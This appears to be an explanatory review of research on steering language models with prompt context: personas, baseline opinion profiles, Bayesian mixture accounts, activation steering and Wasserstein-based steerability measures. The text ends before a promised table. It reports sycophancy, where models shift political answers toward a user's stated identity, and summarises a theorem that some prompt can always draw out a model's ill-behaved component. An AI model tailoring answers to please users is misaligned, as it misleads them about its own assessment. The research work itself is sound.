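# Steerability of language models: how prompt context shifts answers and what counts as base alignment

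## What does it mean to steer a model with a prompt, and what is its baseline?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and generates a reply one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. A prompt often includes other text before the question, such as an instruction, a character for the model to play, a fact about the person asking, or a document. This added text is *steering context* if it may change the answer. Researchers study its effects mostly with opinion questions, which have no correct answer to constrain the model's reply.

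### One question, three prompts

The Political Compass Test, an online quiz, asks respondents to rate 62 statements on a four-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. One statement is "The freer the market, the freer the people." Suppose someone puts it to a model in three separate conversations. In the first, the the statement appears by itself. In the second, the person first tells the model to pretend to be a Republican. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried this technique with 22 demographic groups in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* In the third, the person first says, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

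The instruction to pretend gives the model a *persona*, a character or outlook to adopt. The remark only describes the person asking, who still appears to be asking for the model's own view, not a Republican's. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put this remark before all 62 statements and scored the answers from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The average for OpenAI's GPT-5 moved from about −1.07 on the bare statements to +0.47 after the remark. The older GPT-4o moved less, from −1.12 to −0.50, and stayed on the left.

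A model's behaviour depends on its input and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Each model processed every version of the prompt with the same weights, so only the input differed. A new conversation without the remark starts again from the old input. To someone who sees only the answers, though, a new prompt can look like a new model. *Don't Change My View* (2025) considers a company that quietly rewrites its chatbot's hidden instructions, and proposes that auditors detect such changes by periodically asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers shift.

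Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on chosen examples, whereas persona prompts require no access to the weights, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and edits the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) derives such edits from recorded activations and compares answers with and without them. Both methods generally influence a model more than prompting does, according to *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), but most users lack the computing power or the access to the model's internals.

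### Where the added text goes

Chat systems divide a prompt into messages with different roles. In OpenAI's 2024 list of roles, "developer" (formerly "system") marks messages from whoever builds the application, and "user" marks input from the person typing. The *system prompt* contains instructions from a developer or platform that the model processes before the user's message. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes levels of authority for instructions, and when two instructions conflict, the one from the higher level prevails. It also describes a large set of defaults that developers and users may override.

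Users may not know that a system prompt is present, or that it differs depending on how they access the model. In August 2024, Alex Albert of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the company's default system prompt applied on the Claude website and mobile apps but not in the API, the interface other programs use to call the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* reproduced the post. A researcher who tested Claude through the API was therefore testing it without the default prompt that applied on the website.

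Experimenters have put steering text in both the system prompt and the user's message. Törnberg and Schimmel set no system prompt and put their remark directly before the question. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, wrote personas of 70 to 250 words into the system prompt. They used the second person ("You believe...") so that the model would answer as the character rather than describe it. Miehling and colleagues instead used the system prompt to list principles to abide by, for instance that it is important to keep organised and clean. The user then asks whether a statement about working haphazardly is something the model would say.

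### Base models, post-training and sycophancy

Developers make a chat assistant in two broad stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a *base model*, which predicts how a text continues. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes three common post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce target responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward model to people's preferences between responses, then trains the model to produce high-reward responses while penalising departures from the base model. Direct preference optimisation pursues the same objective using the preference data directly, without a separate reward model.

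People who rate responses at this stage tend to prefer agreement, so training on their ratings plausibly rewards it. This may lead to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the views or expectations it attributes to the user. Törnberg and Schimmel interpret the shift after the conservative-Republican remark largely as sycophancy. Adopting a persona is different, since a model that answers as a Republican on request is doing what the prompt asked. The two can overlap, though, because a model might treat "As a conservative Republican" as a soft instruction about what to write, and Törnberg and Schimmel grant that this probably explains some of the effect.

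### A baseline is a distribution

Given the free-market statement, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, including each answer letter. Software then draws one token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. With the same prompt, a model might therefore agree with the statement in seven conversations out of ten and disagree in the other three.

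Santurkar and colleagues could read these probabilities directly. They took the probability the model assigned to each answer letter, excluded refusals, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. When a provider does not expose the probabilities, or a model writes out reasoning before it answers, the practical alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the true chance of agreement is 70%, ten draws estimate it with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is too imprecise for a single statement. Averaged over 70 statements of similar uncertainty, with ten independent draws each, the standard error falls below two points. Bućan and colleagues ran a 70-item questionnaire ten times for each model under each prompt.

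How much repeated sampling matters depends on the model and the questions. Törnberg and Schimmel took one answer per question in their main experiment, then repeated 500 survey questions three more times, which took 27,000 additional calls. For most combinations of model, question and prompt, the model gave the same letter every time. Answers varied most after the conservative-Republican remark, but even then the typical spread was about a fifth of the average shift. One answer per question would have been enough, but the repeats were needed to establish that.

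These distributions supply the basic vocabulary. A model's *baseline profile* is the distribution of its answers to a fixed set of questions when no steering context is present. Its *steered profile* is the distribution of its answers to the same questions with a given steering context in place. *Prompt steerability* is how far, and in which directions, steering context can move the answers from the baseline profile. Miehling and colleagues give a formal version, in which a profile is a distribution of scores over a set of prompts and steerability is, informally, the degree to which a prompt can pull the steered profile away from the base one. (The choice of a distance between the two is a subject of its own.)

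A model's profile depends on the questions it is asked as well as on the model itself. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave generally liberal answers but aligned with conservatives on religion. A baseline can also include a prompt. Bućan and colleagues, for example, kept a system prompt in their baseline and left out the persona. It is seriously doubtful that any such prompt is neutral, but a baseline can serve as a point of comparison without being neutral.

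### How far a model moves, and where it stands

Steerability is how much a model's answers shift in response to a prompt, whereas alignment, for opinion questions, is how close those answers are to some reference. In an example from Dierking and colleagues, an assistant may suggest recipes with animal products by default but switch at once when told that the user is vegan, so its default is little guide to its ability to switch.

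The researchers fine-tuned models toward one side of a difference in cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism, and tested them throughout training. The trained side soon dominated the default answers. The models also became worse at taking the opposite side on request, which they had initially done well. Further fine-tuning, only on recognising which answer expresses which view, restored much of this lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. This is good evidence that a model's default and its ability to depart from it are different properties.

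Comparisons between finished models give mixed results. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports no apparent correlation between how readily models endorse such limitations by default and how far a prompt can shift them. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest default endorsement and moved the most. Törnberg and Schimmel found a strong correlation (0.80) between how far left a model stood at baseline and how far right it moved after the conservative-Republican remark. These findings need not conflict, because a model that starts far to the left has more room to move right. Baseline position can therefore limit how far a model moves, even though position and steerability are different properties. Törnberg and Schimmel also tested only six models, which is a small sample for a correlation.

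Some papers don't separate how far a prompt moves a model's answers from how closely those answers then match a target group's. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) defines steerability as the ability to adjust to and align with a target group's opinion. Santurkar and colleagues measure how close the model's answers are to the group's after steering, using the best of three prompts for each question. This is sensible if the aim is to imitate a group, but it misleads as a measure of movement. A model that already answered like Democrats and gave the same answers whatever the prompt would score high for steerability toward Democrats. Miehling and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each steered profile against the model's own baseline.

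### Base alignment

The phrase "base alignment" has no settled definition, largely because papers use "base" in different ways. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), the "base" condition is a model without a persona, which the study compares with five political personas, one of them centrist. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026), a "base question" is one to which an experimenter may prepend "I am a Democrat." *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) starts from an "instruction-tuned base model", which is a contradiction if a base model is one without post-training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) studies 120 pairs of "base" and "aligned" models, using "base" as the opposite of "aligned".

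From here on, *base alignment* means how closely a model's baseline profile matches a stated yardstick, such as a population's opinions or a point on a political axis. The model is usually a finished assistant. The term does not refer to the alignment of a base model, which is a separate research topic that defines alignment differently. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether descriptions of AI in pretraining data make a model more prone to deception or power seeking. Its "alignment prior" is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular persona. The study finds that these priors leave traces in the finished assistant, but a political questionnaire does not measure them.

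The definition includes the standard of comparison because whether a baseline counts as aligned depends on that standard. On the 500 most partisan survey questions in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, the six models' baseline answers were closer to those of Democratic-leaning Americans than to those of Republican-leaning ones on 70 to 77% of items. A Democratic campaign looking for a drafting assistant might call that baseline well aligned, while a public broadcaster that wanted an even split between the parties would call it badly skewed, and both would be reading the data correctly.

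Santurkar and colleagues make the dependence explicit, treating alignment as a quantity that varies with the group on the other side of the comparison. They score it from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match between the model's distribution of answers and the group's. Two OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation received these scores:

| Survey respondents | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
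|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The post-trained model, text-davinci-003, is closer to liberals than to any other group, as its reputation suggests, but the base model is closer to every group, including liberals. (Post-training may not be the whole cause, since text-davinci-003 descends from a different base model.) Much of the gap arises because the post-trained model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real liberals disagree with one another. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced each group's spread of opinion with its most common answer, text-davinci-003 matched liberals and moderates well on contentious topics. A standard of comparison therefore has to specify whose opinions count and whether the model should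 reproduce their range or only the most common answer.

Alignment scores from different measures cannot be converted into one another. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares ten models with individual European survey participants, measuring the gap between a person's answer and the model's as a fraction of the answer scale. Average alignment ranges from 0.581 to 0.745. These scores are similar to those in the table, but they are based on different people, questions and formulas, so a 0.7 on one scale does not show what the same model would score on the other.

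## Why does text placed before a question change the answer?

A language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including those in the steering context and the question, so changing either can alter the answer. It is harder to explain why the answers move in a sensible direction, such as becoming more conservative after a remark about being a Republican.

Pretraining explains much of this effect. A model predicts the next word of a document better if it uses clues about what kind of document it is. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". On its own, the last fragment could continue with "a physicist". After the two examples, GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability,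 although its developers had never explicitly trained it to learn from examples in a prompt. Opinions presumably work the same way. A sentence about free markets tends to continue one way in a business editorial and another way in a union newsletter, and a model trained on both can use the preceding text to infer which one it is continuing.

### Context as evidence about a character

Xie and colleagues explain this with a theory in which every pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that governs its text, such as the usual sequence in biographies of name, nationality and occupation. The model receives only the words, so it must infer the concept from them. It then averages the predictions it would make under each concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. This is Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

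For opinion questions, the natural hidden variable is the sort of person whose words the model is continuing. Call it a character, meaning a pattern in text and not a being inside the model. The account then becomes:

P(answer | context, question) = sum over characters of P(character | context) × P(answer | character, question)

Context changes only the first factor, which is how much each character counts toward the answer. Each character still answers as it did before.

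Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised model trained on artificial data converges on the right concept as examples accumulate. The proof requires each example to add more information about the concept than the prompt's odd format destroys. The format is odd because natural documents rarely jump straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They also trained small models on synthetic text with this structure. The models learned from examples in their prompts, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. This is good evidence that the mechanism can produce the effect, but weaker evidence about large commercial models, since the theory assumes a model that fits its pretraining data exactly.

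Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to behaviour in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write a model's output as a weighted sum of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, and show that a prompt changes the weights. Their main theorem states that if the ill-behaved component has any weight and differs enough from the rest, there exists a prompt that will bring it out, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. The consequence for opinions is milder. If training makes a character rare without removing it, context can still bring it out.

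Anyone can split any probability distribution into a weighted sum, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, so no experiment could refute the bare claim that a model is a mixture. The formula above is testable only because it leaves the prompt out of the second factor, where Xie and colleagues include it. Leaving it out amounts to claiming that a character answers the same way whatever else the context contains, which could be false.

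### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two characters, L and R, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 before any context. L agrees with a questionnaire item 90% of the time and R 20% of the time. The baseline chance of agreement is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Now add a statement that R is three times as likely to make as L. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, so the odds of L against R go from 7 : 3 to 7 : 9. L's weight falls to 7/16, about 0.44, and the chance of agreement falls to 0.51. Further statements of the same strength multiply the odds again:

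| Added statements | Odds of L to R | Weight of L | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 : 3 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| One for R | 7 : 9 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Two for R | 7 : 27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Three for R | 7 : 81 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| One for L | 21 : 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

These statements are all equally strong, but their effects differ. The three for R lower agreement by 18, 16 and 9 percentage points, and a fourth would lower it by only 4. The model is approaching *saturation*, the point past which stronger context no longer changes the answer. Political tests of system prompts show a similar levelling off. Adding more statements for R cannot lower agreement below R's own 20%.

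The effects are also unequal. One statement for R moves the answer by 18 points, and one for L moves it by 12. This difference comes entirely from where the model started, though a tester could mistake it for a sign that the model is easier to push right than left. If the two starting weights were swapped, the shifts would be 12 points toward R and 18 toward L.

The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because equal pieces of evidence change the log-odds by equal amounts. Converting log-odds back into probabilities gives an S-shaped curve, so the same piece of evidence changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5.

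Real models also show this S-shaped curve. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, prompts with up to 128 example exchanges. Each exchange asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and supplied the answer that fitted a chosen persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. As the number of examples grew, the probability of a persona-matching answer rose along an S-shaped curve. A formula with four fitted numbers predicted results it had not been fitted to, with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples were needed to make the persona's answers more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

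In Llama, evidence grew more slowly than in the worked example, in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power below one. If that power were one half, to take an illustrative value, three statements for R would count as about 1.7, and agreement would be 0.38 instead of 0.26. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual answers, so it poorly predicts the effect of a single prompt.

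### What post-training adds

A base model treats "Pretend to be a Republican" as text to continue, and a plausible continuation might be a second instruction. Post-training teaches the model to follow the instruction instead. An instruction placed before a question can therefore also change the answer through the model's compliance, even when it gives no evidence about who is writing.

Remarks about the user fit the mixture account imperfectly. "As a conservative Republican" describes the person asking, so something has to connect that person's views to the assistant's answer. Perhaps people who talk to each other in the pretraining text tend to share views, or perhaps the cause is sycophancy, and the formula does not distinguish between these explanations.

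*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the formula, this means a finished chatbot starts with most of its weight on a single character, which is one way post-training can change the baseline.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) took text that a model had written in a role and measured how improbable the model rated each token under two system prompts. Under the role's own prompt, the text was unsurprising from the start. Under "You are a helpful assistant", the opening tokens were highly surprising, but over the next several dozen tokens the average surprise fell toward the level under the role's prompt. On the Bayesian reading, which the paper labels speculative, the in-character text is evidence that shifts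 weight from the Assistant to the role. A model that simply imitated the style of recent text would produce much the same curve, so the result supports the Bayesian reading but doesn't rule out imitation.

A model can also keep answering as the Assistant when the prompt tells it to play someone else. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was told to play a six-year-old but still gave the melting point of iron as 1,538°C. The researchers also told Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to play a student who is bad at mathematics. It solved 91% of the problems, compared with 92.5% when they told it to play a good student.

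### Turning up a system prompt

Dong and colleagues' remedy also gives a clear picture of what a system prompt contributes. At every step they run the model twice on the same conversation, once with the target system prompt and once with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every possible next token a *logit*, a raw score that a function called softmax then converts into a probability. They combine the two sets of logits, *z*, as follows:

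P(next token) = softmax( z_target + α × (z_target − z_default) )

The difference in brackets isolates the effect of the target persona prompt. It boosts tokens that have higher logits under that prompt than under the default assistant prompt, and adds nothing to tokens whose logits are the same under both. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary generation under the target prompt, and setting it to 1 doubles the prompt's effect on the logits, measured from the default. The method needs no retraining, but it roughly doubles the computation and requires access to the logits.

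The researchers tried it on five open models. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-14B:

| Measure | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability with one persona statement (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics accuracy when told to play a weak student | 91.0% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| Mathematics accuracy when told to play a strong student | 92.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| Off-topic questions refused by a restricted assistant | 33.1% | 46.5% | 59.2% |
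| On-topic questions accepted by the same assistant | 88.8% | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| Format and length instructions followed (strict scoring) | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |

The steerability row uses the benchmark of Miehling and colleagues and shows moderate gains. The weak student result is far more striking. It suggests that the ordinary prompt had already moved the logits in the right direction, but too little to change the answer. The researchers ran everything at temperature 0, where the model always outputs its top-scoring token, so a prompt could shift the probabilities a lot without changing the visible answer. A test that records only the top answer would then make the model look unsteerable.

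Amplification has drawbacks, as the strong student's falling accuracy shows. With the default contrast, Llama 3.1 8B went from accepting 99% of on-topic questions at α = 0 to 44% at α = 2, although Dong and colleagues write that acceptance of legitimate questions stays stable or even rises as α increases. Their claim does hold for a variant that replaces the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour, in this case an overly helpful assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. With this variant, Llama still accepted 97% of on-topic questions at α = 2, while its refusals of ordinary off-topic ones rose from 18% to 55%.

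The worked example shows why a stronger persona need not be a more faithful one. The chance of agreement is 0.69 under the default prompt and 0.51 after one statement for R. From these values, the contrast formula gives 0.32 at α = 1 and 0.18 at α = 2, which is below R's own 20%. Reweighting the characters can only give an answer within the range of their own answers, but the contrast formula can go beyond that range and exaggerate a character's views.

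### What the added text does inside the model

Characters and weights describe a model's behaviour from outside. Inside, added text reaches the answer through *attention*, the operation by which the computation at one token draws on earlier tokens. A model has many attention heads that do this in parallel; Llama 2 7B has 32 in each of its 32 layers. For every earlier token *j*, a head computes a key *k* and a value *v*, both lists of numbers. The current token supplies a query *q*, and the head's output is a weighted average of the values:

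output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the key. An extra prompt token adds one term to each sum. If that token takes a share *w* of the attention, the new output is (1 − w) times the old output plus *w* times the new token's value. This resembles the mixture formula, but the head averages internal vectors, which may not correspond to characters.

Activation steering changes the keys and values of existing tokens rather than adding new ones. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, editing one existing token gives an attention head exactly the same output as adding a prompt token would. The proof covers a single head in a single layer and holds the rest of the context fixed. The match also depends on the current token's query, and the error can grow in proportion to that query's distance from the queries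 for which the edit works.

Longer prompts are harder to match with an edit, because each new token can add a constraint that the edit has to satisfy. In tests on the open model OLMo 3 7B, errors tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens. A 200-word persona is therefore unlikely to be equivalent to a single simple edit, at least with this construction.

A prompt intervenes only at the start, whereas researchers who steer activations usually edit them at every token the model generates. Zhu and Zhu therefore edited activations over only a short span beginning at the last token of the prompt, sometimes just at that token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control of continuous editing and did less damage to general ability. In one case, a single edit led a model to begin with "Sorry", and a full refusal followed without further edits.

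That example has two possible explanations, which Zhu and Zhu say their experiments do not distinguish. The edit may leave an internal state that persists through the reply, or the word "Sorry" may influence the rest of the reply because it becomes part of the context. A persona prompt could likewise influence a long answer partly through the answer's opening words.

### A political direction

If context moves a model along a political spectrum, its activations should reflect the shift. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for such evidence in three open models of about seven billion weights each. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American lawmakers and recorded the activations of every attention head. For each head, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the head's activations,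 to predict the lawmaker's position on a liberal–conservative scale that political scientists derive from voting records.

The best linear probe in each model ranked lawmakers left out of the fitting in nearly the right order, with correlations of about 0.85. Probes fitted to shuffled scores reached only about 0.15. Non-linear probes did no better overall, so in this sense political outlook is roughly linear in the activations.

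To test whether the models had simply memorised the lawmakers' scores, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions still correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80, which memorised voting scores would not easily explain. The researchers also added the probes' directions to the activations while the models wrote short political essays. Pushing harder toward the conservative end made the essays more conservative, so the direction influences what a model writes. The study covers only small models and American politics, though *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar intervention shifts political answers in several languages.

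A single direction does not capture all of a model's representation of political lean. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fitted a probe to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on tweets by members of Congress. Given one random tweet from each party, the probe would score the Republican one higher 94.5% of the time. A direction computed from the difference between the two parties' average activations would do so 71.5% of the time, which suggests that the representation has more than one dimension. When Tam removed the probe's direction while the model was writing, some completions became neutral but others kept a political lean. For example, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a complaint about lost physician autonomy.

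### Which observations can tell the accounts apart?

Saturation cannot. Any account in which context adds to the log-odds of an answer predicts S-shaped curves, smaller shifts near the ends and a strong dependence on the starting point. Bigelow and colleagues make the overlap explicit by treating examples in the prompt as evidence and activation steering as a change to the starting weights. Their formula is

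log-odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^k

where *m* is the strength of the steering, *N* is the number of examples, *k* is an exponent below one and the other letters are fitted constants. The two influences simply add up, so a shift in the answers does not reveal which of them caused it. (The sum holds only for moderate steering, and in one further model steering had no clear effect.)

In the worked example, the order of the statements makes no difference, because multiplying odds gives the same result in any order. But the small models that Xie and colleagues trained were sensitive to the order of examples, as large models are. The simple Bayesian account, in which every statement contributes a fixed amount, is therefore wrong in its details. An ideal Bayesian could still be sensitive to order if it treated the prompt as one connected document.

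Direct evidence also suggests that a persona does more than push a model's activations along a single political direction. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican, and recorded its activations for thousands of common words. From these they built axes such as liberal–conservative and good–bad, each the average difference between the activations for opposite words. With no system prompt, those two axes were nearly unrelated. Under the liberal persona, "liberal" aligned with "good" (0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1), and under the conservative persona the relation reversed (−0.47). If the persona had only added the same quantity to every word's activations, that quantity would have cancelled out of the differences and left the axes unchanged.

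The seven other models that Kozlowski and colleagues tested changed in much the same way. These changes count against the single-push picture. However, most relations between words stayed similar under both personas, which may be why a linear probe still works as well as it does. The mixture account is consistent with these results, but they hardly test it, because it allows its characters to differ from one another in any way.

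A sharper test of the mixture would put two questions in the same conversation. After one statement for R, the model in the worked example agrees with an item 51% of the time. This could reflect uncertainty between L and R, or a single moderate character who agrees with about half of all items. Suppose a second item divides L and R exactly as the first does. The moderate's first answer doesn't help predict the second, so the chance of agreement stays at 51%. Under the mixture, agreeing with the first item is evidence for L, which raises the chance of agreeing with the second to 74%. An experiment that starts a new conversation for every item cannot detect this difference.

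## How do researchers measure the distance between baseline and steered answers?

Each question yields two distributions of answers, one at baseline and one with steering context. Researchers reduce many such pairs to a few numbers, and two reasonable methods can differ on which of two shifts is larger. Many current measures build on 2023 work by Santurkar and colleagues, who measured how well a model's answers match a group's rather than how far steering moves them.

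### Matching a group, with and without context

The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by Pew Research, an American polling organisation, and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, first without any added context. A model's *representativeness* is how close these baseline answers come, on average, to a population's answers. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the surveys gave answers closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model did.

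Researchers tested steerability on 500 contentious questions. They told the model to pretend to be a member of a group, gave it an already answered survey question on a topic such as party affiliation, or gave it a short biographical statement.

Most models matched the groups somewhat better after steering. But the improvement was usually similar for every group, so the groups that a model had matched poorly at baseline still lagged behind, and none of the disparities disappeared. This is more striking because the scoring rule favours steering. For each question, it compares one baseline prompt with the best of three steered prompts, so even prompts that moved the answers at random would show some gain. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) later applied the same approach to the reward models used in post-training. It reports no evidence that steering dependably improves their match with a target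 group, and most matched better without steering.

### Wasserstein distance

Survey options usually have an order, and a good measure should account for it. If everyone in a group strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" is wrong by one step, while one that always answers "strongly disagree" is wrong by three. Total variation distance gives both models the same score because it compares the probabilities option by option. Santurkar and colleagues therefore chose the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the number of steps it moves.

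Here is an invented example on a four-point scale:

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Steered | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

The cheapest way to get from the first row to the second is to move 20% of the probability from "strongly agree" to "agree", 30% from "agree" to "disagree" and 10% from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". Each move covers one step, so the distance is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. The largest possible distance on this scale is 3, which makes the normalised distance 0.2. Santurkar and colleagues subtract this normalised distance from 1 and average over questions:

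alignment = average over questions of [ 1 − W(model, group) / (N − 1) ]

where *W* is the Wasserstein distance and *N* is the number of options, not counting refusal.

In the example, all the probability moves the same way, so the distance equals the change in the average answer, from 3.1 to 2.5. That is not always true. If a persona moved a model from an even split between the two middle options to an even split between the two extremes, the average would stay at 2.5 while the distance would be 1. The Wasserstein distance therefore detects polarisation that an average misses. However, it has no sign, so it does not show which way the answers moved. It is also never negative, which means that random variation between runs can only push it above zero. (Controls for noise, and for the effect of adding any text at all, are a separate matter.)

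The result also depends on how researchers obtain the model's distribution of answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) told three newer open models to answer as a typical member of each of 66 national populations. They read off the probabilities of the answer letters, as Santurkar and colleagues had done, and also asked the models to write out the percentages. Average alignment scores were 0.765 to 0.804 for the letter probabilities and 0.843 to 0.875 for the written percentages. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions, but these answers matched those of the human respondents about equally well. The written percentages scored higher because they better matched the spread of real opinion, which is fairly wide, while the letter probabilities were concentrated on one or two options.

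A flat distribution can score well for reasons unrelated to opinion. With no steering, Mongolia was the second-closest match of the 66 to the written percentages of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model that has seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian survey answers being spread almost evenly across the options. For steerability, letter probabilities are the safer choice for measuring what the model will answer, and written percentages for measuring what it can report about a group.

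Averaging over questions also hides whether a model reproduces the correlations between answers. People who support one policy often oppose another, and a model could match the answers to each question separately while getting these correlations wrong. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey. A model fine-tuned on text from particular demographic groups matched those groups more closely on individual questions, but persona prompts reproduced the correlations slightly better. Neither method reproduced them well.

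### From statements to a profile

A measure of movement has to start from the model's own baseline and has to have a direction. The benchmark of Miehling and colleagues does both. It uses a collection of short statements from Anthropic, sorted by trait and by direction. "I am cold and aloof", for example, counts against agreeableness. The researchers kept 32 traits, including risk-seeking, narcissism and political liberalism, and ran the same procedure on each:

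1. They split the statements in each direction into 100 for steering and 200 for profiling, so that no model is tested on a sentence from its own prompt.
2. They drew *k* steering statements from one direction and listed them in the system prompt as principles to abide by. They call *k* the steering budget.
3. They asked whether a profiling statement was something the model would say, and recorded whichever of "yes" and "no" had the higher probability. The profiling statements came from both directions, so a model that says yes to everything ends up near the middle rather than at the top.
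4. They combined the answers into a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 that represents an estimate of a probability.

A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, which here tally the answers for and against the trait. α rises when the model says yes to a statement that expresses the trait or no to one that opposes it, and β rises when the model gives the opposite answer. Each answer adds 2(*c* − 0.5), where *c* is a confidence score between 0.5 and 1 for the statement's label. A statement with a confidence of 0.96 adds 0.92, while one with a confidence of 0.5 adds nothing. The distribution's mean is α / (α + β), and the distribution narrows as answers accumulate.

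Because only the likelier answer counts, a prompt can shift the probabilities without changing the profile, although over many statements some answers will flip.

### Steering capacity and the two indices

The *steering capacity* in a given direction is the Wasserstein distance between the baseline profile and the profile of a model that gives every answer in that direction. Call the two extreme profiles "top" and "bottom". The steerability indices are then

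upward index = [ W(baseline, top) − W(steered up, top) ] / W(top, bottom)

downward index = [ W(baseline, bottom) − W(steered down, bottom) ] / W(top, bottom)

Each numerator is the distance to the extreme before steering minus the distance after it. The index always lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if the model moved in the prompted direction and negative if it moved in the opposite direction.

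Suppose each profile is a single point on a scale from 0 to 1, and distance is the difference between two points. A model has a baseline of 0.8, which steering up raises to 0.9 and steering down lowers to 0.3. The upward index is (0.2 − 0.1) / 1 = 0.1, and the downward index is (0.8 − 0.3) / 1 = 0.5. The downward index is five times as large mostly because the model had more room to move down. It covered 50% of the 0.2 above its baseline and 62.5% of the 0.8 below it, so relative to the available room, it is almost as easy to steer up as down.

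The formula for the indices divides by the length of the whole scale, so a skewed baseline limits how large an index can be. Miehling and colleagues nevertheless describe the indices as showing how far a profile moves relative to its steering capacity. Llama 3 8B had a baseline of 0.990 for political liberalism, so its upward index could hardly exceed 0.01 even if the model followed every liberal prompt perfectly. A score near zero would therefore not show whether the model resisted the prompts.

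### What the benchmark found

Miehling and colleagues tested six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. These models are now old, so the numbers are best read as an illustration of the method. The table gives *one-shot* results, which use a single steering statement. The baseline column averages the published baselines over all 32 traits, and the next column averages four groups of traits: personality, politics, ethics and risks. Downward indices appear as positive numbers, as in the formula.

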